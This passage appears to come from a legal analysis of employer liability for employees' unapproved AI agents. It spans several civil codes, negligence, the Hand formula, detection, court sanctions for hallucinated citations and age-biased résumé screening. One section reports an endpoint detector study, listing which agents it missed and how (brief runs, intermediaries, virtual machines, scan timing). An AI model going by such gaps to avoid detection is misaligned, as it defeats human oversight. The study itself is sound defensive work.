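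If the insurer pays, it can recover from the handler only within limits. The German Federal Labor Court (BAG, 1992) extended those limits to all work done for the business. In that case, a building company sued its foreman after a gas explosion caused 244,263 marks in damage, part of which its insurance did not cover. Under the court's scale, an employee usually bears the whole loss for gross negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and nothing for the slightest negligence. The court reasoned that the employer should carry much of the risk because it takes the profits and designs the work. A handler who knowingly broke a written ban is more likely to have been grossly negligent, and so to bear the whole loss.

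### France: why the lack of authorization is not enough

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes employers liable for damage that employees cause "in the functions" for which they were hired. Parents and craftsmen can avoid liability under the article by proving that they could not have prevented the act, but French Business Law's text of the article contains no such defense for employers. French courts have confirmed that employers cannot avoid liability by proving that they did nothing wrong, most recently in a 2021 ruling quoted in law professor Philippe Delebecque's *La responsabilité des commettants pour le fait de leurs préposés*.

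The employer's one substantial defense is that the employee abused the job. The leading ruling is *Société d'assurances La Cité v. Héro* (1988), from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The insurer La Cité had sent an inspector, Héro, to sell policies in people's homes. He sold several to a Mme Guyot and embezzled what she paid. The court held that an employer escapes liability only if the employee acted outside the job, without authorization, and for purposes unrelated to it. La Cité had not authorized the embezzlement, but the defense failed because selling policies was Héro's job and Guyot had no doubt that he was acting for the company.

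Requiring the employer to prove all three conditions settled a long dispute within the court. Its second civil chamber had held employers liable only if the act served the purpose of the job, while its criminal chamber accepted a looser link to the job. Each condition alone would be too easy to meet. Almost no employer authorizes a wrong, so if lack of authorization were enough, a company could escape liability to strangers through an internal rule they had never seen. If a purpose unrelated to the job were enough, compensation would depend on the employee's private motives, which the victim cannot know.

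Employers usually fail to meet the requirement that the act was outside the job. According to Delebecque, courts look at whether the employee acted during working hours, at the workplace, or with means that the job supplied, and one such link tends to be enough to place the act within the job. Air France was liable for baggage handlers who stole banknotes while loading aircraft. Another company was liable for a worker who killed his superior in the workshop just after learning of his own dismissal.

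The claims handler who wants to clear the backlog meets at most one of the conditions, lack of authorization, and meets none if the line manager approved the agent. When the handler instead builds a program to sell or takes revenge, the purpose is unrelated to the job, but the insurer would probably still be liable because the handler used its login to open its records. Morrisons might well have lost in France on the same reasoning, since Andrew Skelton obtained the payroll file through his work.

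The defense succeeds in two situations. The employer is not liable if the victim knew that the employee was acting privately, or could not reasonably have believed otherwise. French criminal judges have also cleared security companies whose guards stole or burned the property they were there to protect, because the guards did what they were supposed to prevent. An insurer might try that argument if a member of its data security staff leaked its records, but not if a claims handler did. These exceptions rarely affect policyholders, because French courts direct them to contract law, where Delebecque considers the abuse defense largely theoretical.

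The employee may owe the victim nothing. This rule comes from *Costedoat*, in which a helicopter pilot sprayed herbicide on rice fields and the wind carried it onto a neighbor's plants. An appeal court held the pilot liable because he should not have flown in that weather. The full Cour de cassation (2000) reversed, since nobody claimed that he had exceeded the limits of his assigned task. His carelessness could still make his employer liable. In practice, a French claimant must prove the employee's fault to collect from the employer, even when the employee owes nothing.

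It is less clear whether an employee who breaks an AI policy stays within those limits. According to Delebecque, employees exceed them only by acting for a purpose unrelated to the job or outside the job altogether, so the helpful handler would be immune despite the ban. An employee who commits an intentional crime loses the protection. In *Cousin* (2001), an accountant was convicted of using forged documents to obtain subsidies for his company and had to compensate the victims himself. The court added that an order from the employer would not have changed this.

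The employer is also unlikely to recover its losses from the employee. Delebecque notes that an employer can consider suing an employee who simply disobeyed orders, but French labor law makes employees liable to their employer only for *faute lourde*, a very serious fault that normally involves an intention to harm the employer. A handler trying to reduce the backlog had no such intention.

### The Netherlands and Japan

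Article 6:170 of the Dutch Civil Code makes the employer liable for an employee's fault if the assigned task increased the risk of that fault and the employer had control over the conduct through their legal relationship. In *Olie op het vuur*, a commentary on a Dutch Supreme Court ruling about the link between task and fault, Lindenbergh (2008) calls this a pure form of strict liability. The employer cannot avoid liability by proving careful supervision. The claimant must still prove a fault by the employee, so the article does not resolve cases where the employee handled the AI system carefully.

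The Dutch requirement of control gives little protection to an employer that knew nothing about the system. The insurer had the right to tell the handler how to process claims, whether or not it used that right. The requirement that the task increased the risk is also easily met, because the job gave the handler the login, the records and the backlog. Employer and employee are both liable to the victim, but between them the employer normally bears the whole loss unless the damage resulted from the employee's intent or deliberate recklessness. Knowingly breaking a ban does not amount to either if the handler honestly thought the agent was safe.

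Article 715 of Japan's *Civil Code* looks much more like the German rule. In the English version on the government website Japanese Law Translation, an employer is liable for damage that an employee inflicts on others in carrying out the business, unless it took reasonable care over the appointment and supervision, or care would have made no difference. Under that text, a company with a good AI policy and regular checks could avoid liability. In practice, Japanese courts almost never accept this defense, and lawyers commonly describe the liability as close to strict, whereas the similar German defense can protect a careful employer.

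Japanese courts ask whether the act appeared to belong to the employee's duties. A victim who knew that it did not, or who was grossly negligent in not noticing, cannot rely on the appearance. A refusal letter sent from the insurer's own address easily meets this test. The neighbor saw no letter and did not rely on appearances, but courts have applied the same test to road accidents in company cars that employees had borrowed for private trips, where the victims had not relied on appearances either. The rule also covers privacy, since the Japanese firm Monolith Law Office treats article 715 as the basic ground for holding a company liable when its employee defames people or invades their privacy.

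Article 715 of Japan's Civil Code preserves the employer's right to reimbursement from the employee, but the courts have limited it. In 1976 the Supreme Court of Japan let a company recover only a quarter of its loss from a driver who had crashed its tank truck, holding that good faith limits the claim to a fair share.

### The claims handler under four codes

The table assumes that the handler wanted to clear the backlog, was careless, and broke a written ban.

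| Country | Who pays the refused policyholder | Who pays the neighbor | Is good supervision a defense? | Can the insurer recover from the handler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Insurer, under the contract | Insurer, unless it proves its care; the handler is also liable | Yes against the neighbor, no against the policyholder | Usually all for gross negligence, a share for ordinary negligence |
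| France | Insurer, under the contract | Insurer; the handler is probably immune | No | Hardly ever |
| Netherlands | Insurer, under the contract | Insurer and handler | No | Only for intent or deliberate recklessness |
| Japan | Insurer, under the contract | Insurer and handler | In the code, but almost never in court | Yes, but only a fair share |

The policyholder can rely on the contract in all four countries, as in common-law ones. The differences between the codes affect only the neighbor's claim, and only in Germany is there a real risk that the employer can avoid liability to the neighbor. To do so, the German insurer has to prove both that it chose and supervised its staff with care and that it was properly organized. It would struggle to prove proper organization if its logs showed one login opening hundreds of files a night and nobody was checking the logs.

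### What the EU left to national law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have made some of these claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The presumption would also have covered a breach by someone for whom the defendant was responsible, such as an employee. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

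The directive would not have harmonized the rules in the table. It left the definition of fault, the types of compensable damage and the employer's responsibility for its staff to each member state. Its withdrawal removed planned help with evidence, but the insurer's customers would have gained little from that help. The EU's AI Act classes software for pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, but not software that decides home insurance claims, so the disclosure rule would probably not have covered the handler's agent. For systems outside the high-risk class, the presumption of causation would have applied only where a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The directive would have helped the neighbor even less, because a page left open to the public causes harm without any decision by an AI.

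A German claimant still benefits from section 831's presumption that the employer was at fault, but the presumption does not cover how the software worked. French and Dutch claimants have no supervision defense to overcome, but they must prove under national rules of evidence that the employee was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. If the handler kept no record of what the agent read or why it refused a claim, the claimant may have little evidence of either.

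## The organization's own negligence

Vicarious liability gives the injured person nothing when the employee took proper care, and in England and most of the United States it also fails when the employee acted out of spite. The injured person can still claim that the organization itself was negligent because it failed to do something a reasonable organization would have done. An organization that never knew about the AI system will reply that it could not have guarded against it.

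Some American courts bar this claim once the employer admits vicarious liability. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the California Supreme Court barred claims that an employer had negligently hired a truck driver and entrusted the truck to him, because the employer already had to pay the driver's whole share of the damages. An insurer in California might therefore admit vicarious liability for its claims handler partly to keep a jury from hearing how it supervised its staff.

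### Whether the organization owed a duty

Courts readily find a duty of care where carelessness could cause physical injury, but they are more cautious about leaked data and lost money. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim after hackers breached a British electronics retailer's systems. The retailer already had a statutory duty to protect the data, so the judge saw no need for another. Distress alone also does not count as damage in negligence. British Columbia's courts also struck out the negligence claim against ICBC, the public insurer whose adjuster sold customers' details.

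The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen the personal details of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used some of them to file false tax returns. The court held that an employer that requires employees to provide such information and stores it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the employees could recover purely financial losses. Customers of Community Bank, which has branches in the state, could argue that a bank that collects Social Security numbers creates the same risk. Courts in other states have disagreed about whether this duty exists, so the neighbor's claim against the insurer may depend on where the neighbor lives.

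The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement does not help the neighbor on this point. It does not cover data protection, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group. The Taskforce expects a careless user of AI to be liable in ordinary negligence for foreseeable harm, but an insurer that knew nothing of the agent will argue that the user was its handler, not the insurer.

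### Supervision, entrustment and security

The most obvious claim is negligent supervision. Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes an employer liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an employee. American courts usually also require the claimant to show that the employer knew, or should have known, that the particular employee was a danger to others. An employer has no such warning about a claims handler with a clean record. The claimant will do better by arguing that the employer supervised the work poorly, for instance by showing that nobody ever read a sample of the refusal letters.

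Negligent entrustment covers people who hand something dangerous to a person they have reason to think will misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The insurer entrusted the handler with a login and thousands of customer files, but the American rule developed around physical objects, and a court would have to extend it to credentials. Even then, the insurer had good reason to trust the handler, who was competent at claims. The argument would be much stronger if the insurer had already caught the handler connecting outside software to the records and left the handler's access unchanged.

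A claim for inadequate security avoids both problems, because it does not depend on what the insurer knew about the handler or about AI. Criminals steal passwords, so any company that holds medical details should expect someone to use a genuine login to read files in bulk. The company can limit how many records one login opens and raise an alert when the number jumps. Those precautions would also have caught the agent.

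The insurer cannot avoid liability by arguing that it foresaw thieves but not agents. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords found for the boy because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the exposure of customer files was foreseeable even if the agent was not. This helps the people whose details appeared on the web page more than the refused policyholders, whose loss came from bad decisions rather than a breach of confidentiality.

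### Duties that an organization cannot pass on

In a few relationships, English law imposes a non-delegable duty, which makes an organization liable if whoever it gives the work to is careless, even if the organization itself took care. Employers owe their staff such a duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients.

The Taskforce added these duties to its statement only after public consultation, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Its example is an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere explains that diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya, the trust is likely to be liable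 even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI, and it can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

In the Taskforce's example, the trust chose its tool. Suppose instead that a radiologist with too many scans to read puts some of them through an application the trust never approved, and the application misses a tumor. The trust's ignorance should make no difference, because its duty concerns the diagnosis, and the application performed part of that diagnosis. The trust is worse off than one that bought the tool. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses the value of an indemnity in the purchase contract, but this trust has no such contract. To recover from the developer, it would have to rely on the 1978 statute, which helps only if the developer is itself liable to the patient.

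The outcome is less certain if nobody was careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), where a pupil suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, the UK Supreme Court included the contractor's negligence among the conditions for a non-delegable duty. Clyde & Co expects that if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, the defense will argue that there was no breach, and the patient may have to pursue the developer. A claimant can therefore rely on the duty even if the organization did not know about the AI system, but probably still has to show that someone was at fault.

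The claims handler's victims cannot rely on a non-delegable duty. Such duties mostly protect people in an organization's care, such as patients, pupils and employees, and neither a policyholder nor a neighbor is in an insurer's care.

### What precautions cost and what they prevent

American judges often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner is negligent if

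B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and how much it would reduce P × L.

The figures below are hypothetical. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 employees and a 10% chance each year that an unauthorized AI system causes $3 million of harm to customers and other outsiders. The expected harm is $300,000 a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented per year | Required by the formula? |
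|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval route that answers requests within two days | $60,000 | 40% | $120,000 | Yes |
| Inventory of AI tools, kept current by scans | $50,000 | 40% | $120,000 | Yes |
| Blocking, with no approved alternative | $340,000 | 50% | $150,000 | No |
| Blocking, with an approved alternative | $70,000 | 50% | $150,000 | Yes |

Blocking software accounts for only $40,000 of the cost of blocking, and the rest is lost work. If 500 employees each lose an hour a month, at $50 an hour, the insurer loses $300,000 a year. An approved tool that does most of the same jobs might cut that loss to $30,000. The table leaves out the cost of the approved tool, on the assumption that the insurer would buy it anyway.

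The precautions overlap, so the benefit of each depends on which are already in place. The approval route reduces the expected harm from $300,000 to $180,000. An inventory then prevents 40% of the remainder, or $72,000, which still exceeds its cost. That leaves $108,000 of expected harm, and blocking would prevent $54,000 of it at a cost of $70,000. On these numbers, an insurer with the first two precautions is not negligent for leaving the tools unblocked. A hospital facing ten times the harm would be negligent for doing so, since blocking would prevent $540,000 of harm a year.

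The shares of harm prevented are the weakest inputs. Early blocking seems to have worked for the one operator that reported no unauthorized use to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues. But Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of workplace AI rules in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. Blocking on the company network also doesn't stop an employee from moving the work to a personal device.

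L must also measure harm to the people an organization injures. IBM's figure for the extra cost of breaches at companies with a lot of shadow AI covers the companies' own losses instead. Hand wrote in 1940 that the factors were practically impossible to quantify, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. The arithmetic is still a useful check on an organization's claim that a precaution was too expensive, because the organization has to state what the precaution would have cost and what it expected to happen without it.

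### Common practice as a defense

An organization accused of failing to look for unauthorized AI can point out that most others don't look either. IBM's study of breached organizations supports this, since most of them had no policy on unauthorized AI.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument that following common practice is enough to show reasonable care. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Radio weather reports would have persuaded the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left crews to bring their own. Hand accepted that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but he held the tugs' owner liable because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

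The case does not make every new device compulsory. Hand relied on the fact that radio sets were cheap and reasonably reliable, and that the captains would have acted on the warnings. A claimant who says that the insurer should have scanned its computers for AI agents has to prove that the scanners were also cheap and reasonably reliable, and that the insurer would have acted on the results. English courts also refuse to treat common practice as conclusive. Even professionals, whom courts judge by the standards of their peers, can be negligent if the accepted practice does not withstand logical analysis.

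### What the insurer could have found

The insurer could have detected the agent most easily from its own logs, which showed one login opening hundreds of files a night, something no human handler does. It could flag this pattern without a list of AI companies, and the rule would work wherever the agent runs, as long as the agent reads the insurer's records. The insurer would struggle to call this precaution expensive, because it already had the data.

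Tools that look for AI itself each detect only some uses of it. Network monitoring compares traffic with a catalog of known services. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, for example, lists more than 31,000 applications and cannot discover any that are missing from its catalog. As Canale and Soulis point out, network monitoring cannot distinguish an unapproved script from an approved application if both use the same AI provider. It also cannot detect a model that runs on the laptop itself, because the model produces no traffic. Software inventories list installed products, so they miss a script of a few dozen lines that has no installer. To find the public web page, which sat on someone else's server, the insurer needed another method, such as searching the web for its own name.

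Endpoint detectors run on the employee's computer. Canale and Soulis's November 2026 study tested Agent Detector, a Windows detector they had built, which looks for programs that communicate with an AI model and checks whether they also run commands. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that stayed connected to AI services and ran harmless commands. They also set up nine ordinary workloads, such as downloading and building software. Three of the nine were "twins", each identical to an agent except that it connected to a service unrelated to AI. The researchers ran everything on one laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

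| Detector, with ordinary user rights | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of common scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Each entry shows the result in most of the five runs. The two detectors that relied on behavior alone flagged all three twins, because an agent and an ordinary script can behave identically. Agent Detector avoided this by identifying the service at the other end of the connection. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

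Twelve agents are too few to establish a rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the share found runs from 74% to 100%. The researchers had also corrected the detector after seeing it fail on some of the same cases, and they ran each scan seconds after the agent started, when it is easiest to detect. In a separate test, they scanned for one intermittent agent at 40 random moments and found it 15 times (38%).

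A detector has many more chances to find an agent that works for weeks. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it. But scans and agents both tend to run on regular schedules. In the administrator runs, the detector missed the intermittent agent all five times because the scans kept falling just after the agent closed its connection. Varying the scan times would reduce this problem.

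Repeated scans would still leave other gaps. Several AI providers share their network addresses with unrelated services, so to recognize connections to these providers, the detector relies on a temporary Windows record of recently contacted sites. In the tests it lost track of every such connection within five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that stays connected. The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one inside a virtual machine.

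The study gives a claimant good evidence that scanning would be a small burden. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. The software is open source. The study gives much weaker evidence that a reasonable insurer would have found this particular agent, so the claimant should rely first on the login records.

### Limits on monitoring staff

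The law limits how an employer can look for unauthorized AI. In the European Union, scanning employees' computers counts as processing their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis set out the main requirements. The employer needs a legal basis, which will normally be its legitimate interest in securing its systems, because employees are rarely free to refuse consent. It must collect no more than it needs and tell staff what it collects. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must assess the effects beforehand.

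French law also requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring device before using it to collect information about them, and employers with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. Even a scan that records only the names of AI tools can become intrusive, because hourly results build up a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

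American employers have more freedom to monitor their own equipment, although some states, including New York, require them to give staff written notice. In either place, employers have much less right to search a personal phone or private chatbot account.

A court will not find an organization negligent for refusing to monitor its staff in ways these limits prohibit, and the cost of consultation and assessment counts toward B. But the rules mostly restrict how an employer monitors. A French insurer could still have run an inventory by consulting its works council, telling its staff and recording the names of tools without reading anyone's prompts, so privacy law would be a poor excuse for not having one.

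### What a written policy is worth

No court appears to have decided a negligence claim against an organization over an employee's unapproved AI. The closest rulings concern lawyers who filed court papers containing citations that AI had invented. Judges in these cases have had to decide whether to punish the firm as well as the lawyer, and several of the firms had written AI policies.

The most detailed ruling is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. Two of its motions contained five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and did not check the answers. William Cranford, who drafted and filed the motions, reviewed Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors.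 William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not review the other.

Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that AI research could look convincing but be wrong. Its policy required written permission from a practice group leader and a full check of the results. Reeves admitted that he knew of the restrictions and broke them. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. After the misconduct came to light, the firm had also paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in its lawyers' earlier filings.

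The ruling helps organizations that have a policy, but its value in a negligence case is limited. Rule 11, the federal rule on false or baseless court papers, did not apply to this kind of motion, so the judge had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. A firm can be negligent without coming close to bad faith. Where Rule 11 does apply, it makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. As with vicarious liability, a good policy then does little to protect the firm.

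A negligence claimant could also use some of the evidence. Lunsford told the court that he had never received a request for permission to use ChatGPT, although the policy was almost two years old. Meanwhile, Reeves had begun using it for other work, such as background research on witnesses. A firm that receives no requests under such a rule might reasonably ask whether its lawyers are not using the tools or are using them without permission. Practice group leaders did not need permission, and the firm conceded that it had to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what a senior colleague adds. The retired judge Artigliere (2025) stresses in *When AI Policies Fail* that the firm was well resourced, had written policies and an AI committee, and had earned more than $40 million from its client since 2020.

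Other judges have punished individuals and spared firms, often because of what the firm did afterwards. A bankruptcy judge in Alabama reprimanded a lawyer at Gordon Rees but not the firm, which had paid its opponents more than $55,000 and introduced a policy on checking citations, according to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. The judge still ordered the firm to send the ruling and its new policies to all its lawyers, in an opinion excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A federal judge in Oregon imposed no formal sanctions on the firm Buchalter after an associate took the blame and the firm promised training, according to the ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*.

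In a Kansas patent case, the judge fined one lawyer $5,000 and two others $3,000 each, and ordered one of them to file a description of the firm's procedures (Law360, *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, one lawyer had to pay $4,000 and another had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

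These outcomes are only a partial guide to claims for damages. Judges impose sanctions to deter, so a firm that repairs its procedures has already done much of what the judge wants. Negligence depends on what the organization did before the harm, so later improvements cannot undo a breach. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the claimant also cannot use those improvements to prove a breach.

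A firm is also more exposed to a claim of negligent supervision when an employee has made a similar mistake before. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of about 440 lawyers that had replaced a rule requiring prior approval with one requiring only careful review. The lawyer who drafted the faulty brief had already been sanctioned by another court over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations. Given that history, the employer can no longer say that it had no reason to watch this employee.

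### Causation and damage

The claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened if the organization had taken the precaution it neglected. This is hard to show when the missing precaution is a written rule. Reeves knew his firm's rule and broke it, and many employees admit in surveys to doing the same. An insurer that had no such rule can therefore argue that the handler would have ignored one. That argument is much harder to make about a technical control. Cutting off the login after a hundred files in a night would have stopped the agent even if the handler ignored the rules.

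Missing records make causation harder to prove, and English law has several ways of dealing with this. One is to treat the claimant's evidence benevolently, which would help a policyholder whose claim was refused if the insurer should have kept a log of the agent's work and did not. Mandagere adds that experts may be able to make up for the missing records by experiment. An expert could rerun the agent on the same claims if the handler kept the instructions and the provider still offers that version of the model.

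The Taskforce also considers two exceptions to the ordinary test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and no one could prove scientifically which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held it sufficient that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that courts might treat an inscrutable AI similarly. The second exception applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then need only show that the defendant's breach materially contributed to the harm. A case like the insurer's rarely needs either exception, because the main question is what the insurer's systems would have stopped, and ordinary evidence can answer it.

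People whose data leaked may also struggle to prove a loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people whose credit files contained a false terrorism alert could not claim damages in federal court if the company had never sent the files to anyone. The neighbor's claim may similarly depend on whether a stranger opened the web page, and the hosting company's access records may be the only evidence of that. The refused policyholders have an obvious loss, but a court can reduce their damages if they made it worse. Someone who had the means to repair a leaking pipe but left it for months after the refusal would recover less.

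### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, defendants may not answer these claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI alleged to have caused the harm. The handler, for instance, could not defend a lawsuit by saying that the agent alone decided to refuse the water damage claims.

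The law does not impose liability without fault, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A defendant may not argue that the AI acted by itself but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and much the same facts can support either argument. The Taskforce reaches a similar position in England without legislation.

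The statute's word "used" is hard to apply to unauthorized systems. A court could find that the insurer used the agent through its claims handler, who ran it on the insurer's claims with the insurer's login. That reading fits a vicarious claim, in which the insurer is held responsible for the handler's conduct. When the claim concerns the insurer's own negligence, the insurer can argue that it never used the agent, so the statute's bar on blaming the agent's autonomy does not apply. That argument helps the insurer little, because the agent's autonomy does not explain why nobody checked the logs. A better defense, which the statute still allows, is that the insurer could not reasonably have foreseen or found the agent. The insurer can also ask the court to assign part of the fault to the handler and to the company that made the coding tool.

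## Discrimination by a hiring or management tool nobody approved

If an employee's AI system helped decide whom a company hired, the company usually can't defend a discrimination claim by showing that it had no reasonable way of finding the system, though it can raise that defense against a negligence claim. Discrimination statutes in Britain and the United States treat a rejected application as the employer's decision, even if only one manager knew how it was made.

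Suppose a manager at a logistics company receives 400 applications for customer service jobs. The manager builds a résumé-screening agent on a personal account with an AI provider. The manager gives it the résumés of the team's best performers, most of whom are in their twenties, and asks it to find similar people. The agent gives lower scores to applicants with long careers or early graduation dates. The manager enters its choices in the company's recruitment system, which sends out rejection letters, and the personnel department notices nothing odd. One of the rejected applicants is 57 and has done the same work for ten years.

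### Section 109 and "all reasonable steps"

In Great Britain, section 109 of the *Equality Act 2010* treats anything an employee does in the course of employment as also done by the employer, whether or not the employer knew or approved. In *Jones v Tower Boot* (1997), the Court of Appeal told tribunals to give "in the course of employment" its everyday meaning and ignore the case law on torts, even though the phrase resembles the test for vicarious liability.

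The everyday meaning of "course of employment" still has limits. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *John J Campbell v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), a hospital worker racially abused a union official during a break, in an argument over union subscriptions. The hospital was not liable because the quarrel was a personal matter between a member and the union. Shortlisting applicants, by contrast, is plainly part of a manager's job.

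The 57-year-old would probably claim indirect discrimination, which requires a practice that puts older people at a particular disadvantage and that the employer cannot justify as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The manager's good intentions would not defeat the claim, and the company would struggle to justify a selection method it did not know existed.

The remaining defence is section 109(4), which protects an employer that took all reasonable steps to prevent the employee from doing "that thing" or "anything of that description". According to Torque Law's *The all reasonable steps defence*, Britain's equality commission takes this to mean that the employer could not have been expected to take any further step.

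The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Allay (UK) Ltd v Mr S Gehlen* (2021) shows how an employer with a policy and a training program can still fail in its defense. A colleague had repeatedly made racist remarks to Gehlen, including that he should work in a corner shop. The employer pointed to its anti-harassment training, but the barrister England (2021) recounts in *A statutory defence for discrimination* that it had given the training about 20 months before Gehlen started work and that the slides did not mention race. One employee heard a racist remark and did not report it, and a manager who learned of the remarks took no further action himself.

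The original tribunal called the training "stale", and the appeal tribunal agreed that the defense failed. The appeal tribunal asked what steps the employer had taken, whether they were reasonable, and whether the employer should reasonably have taken others. A further step can be reasonable even if it probably would not have prevented the discrimination, as long as it had a realistic prospect of doing so. Cost and effort also matter, but the employer must prove that a step was not worth taking. Here the employer had retrained the harasser after the event, which suggested that it thought training would work.

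Fair recruitment training from before managers had AI agents would look out of date for the same reason. A ban on unapproved software helps the logistics company less than it might expect, because the company must try to prevent discrimination. If it wrote the ban to protect customer data and never connected it with hiring, the ban does little to show that it tried. The applicant could also suggest the inexpensive further step of comparing rejection rates by age in the company's own recruitment system and asking managers with unusual results how they choose.

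The defense can succeed. In the hospital case, the appeal tribunal also approved the finding that the hospital had taken all reasonable steps, although it did not need to decide the point. The worker had received equality training only days before the incident, and nobody had suggested anything more the hospital could have done. In *Gehlen*, the appeal tribunal accepted that an employer might succeed if an employee had contempt for good training and the employer did not know the harassment was continuing. Not knowing about the misconduct therefore helps only an employer that has already made a serious effort to prevent it.

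An employer that discovers discrimination can also keep the defense by trying to stop it. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of a shop owner who learns that an employee refuses to serve disabled customers, orders the employee to stop and arranges training. If the employee carries on, the owner may avoid liability. The Act makes the employee personally liable even when the employer has this defense, so the customer could still sue the employee. The rejected applicant could likewise sue the manager.

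### Proving discrimination in the United States

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over.

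Disparate treatment would be easy to show if the manager had told the agent to avoid older applicants. It would also be reasonable to infer if the manager saw that the agent was rejecting them because of their age and let it continue. The personnel department's ignorance would not matter, since the manager made the decision. But if the manager noticed nothing, there is no discriminatory intent to prove, and the applicant must rely on a disparate impact claim.

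Experts begin with selection rates. Suppose half of the 400 applicants are 40 or older.

| Age group | Applicants | Chosen for interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 40 and over | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The ratio of the rates is 15/30, or 0.5. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) suggests adverse impact. The guidelines do not apply to age claims, though lawyers often borrow the ratio, and courts usually also want evidence that the gap is not due to chance. A common test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

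z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the overall rate, 90/400 or 22.5%. The difference of 15 percentage points is about 3.6 standard errors. Courts generally look for two or three, so this gap would meet that threshold.

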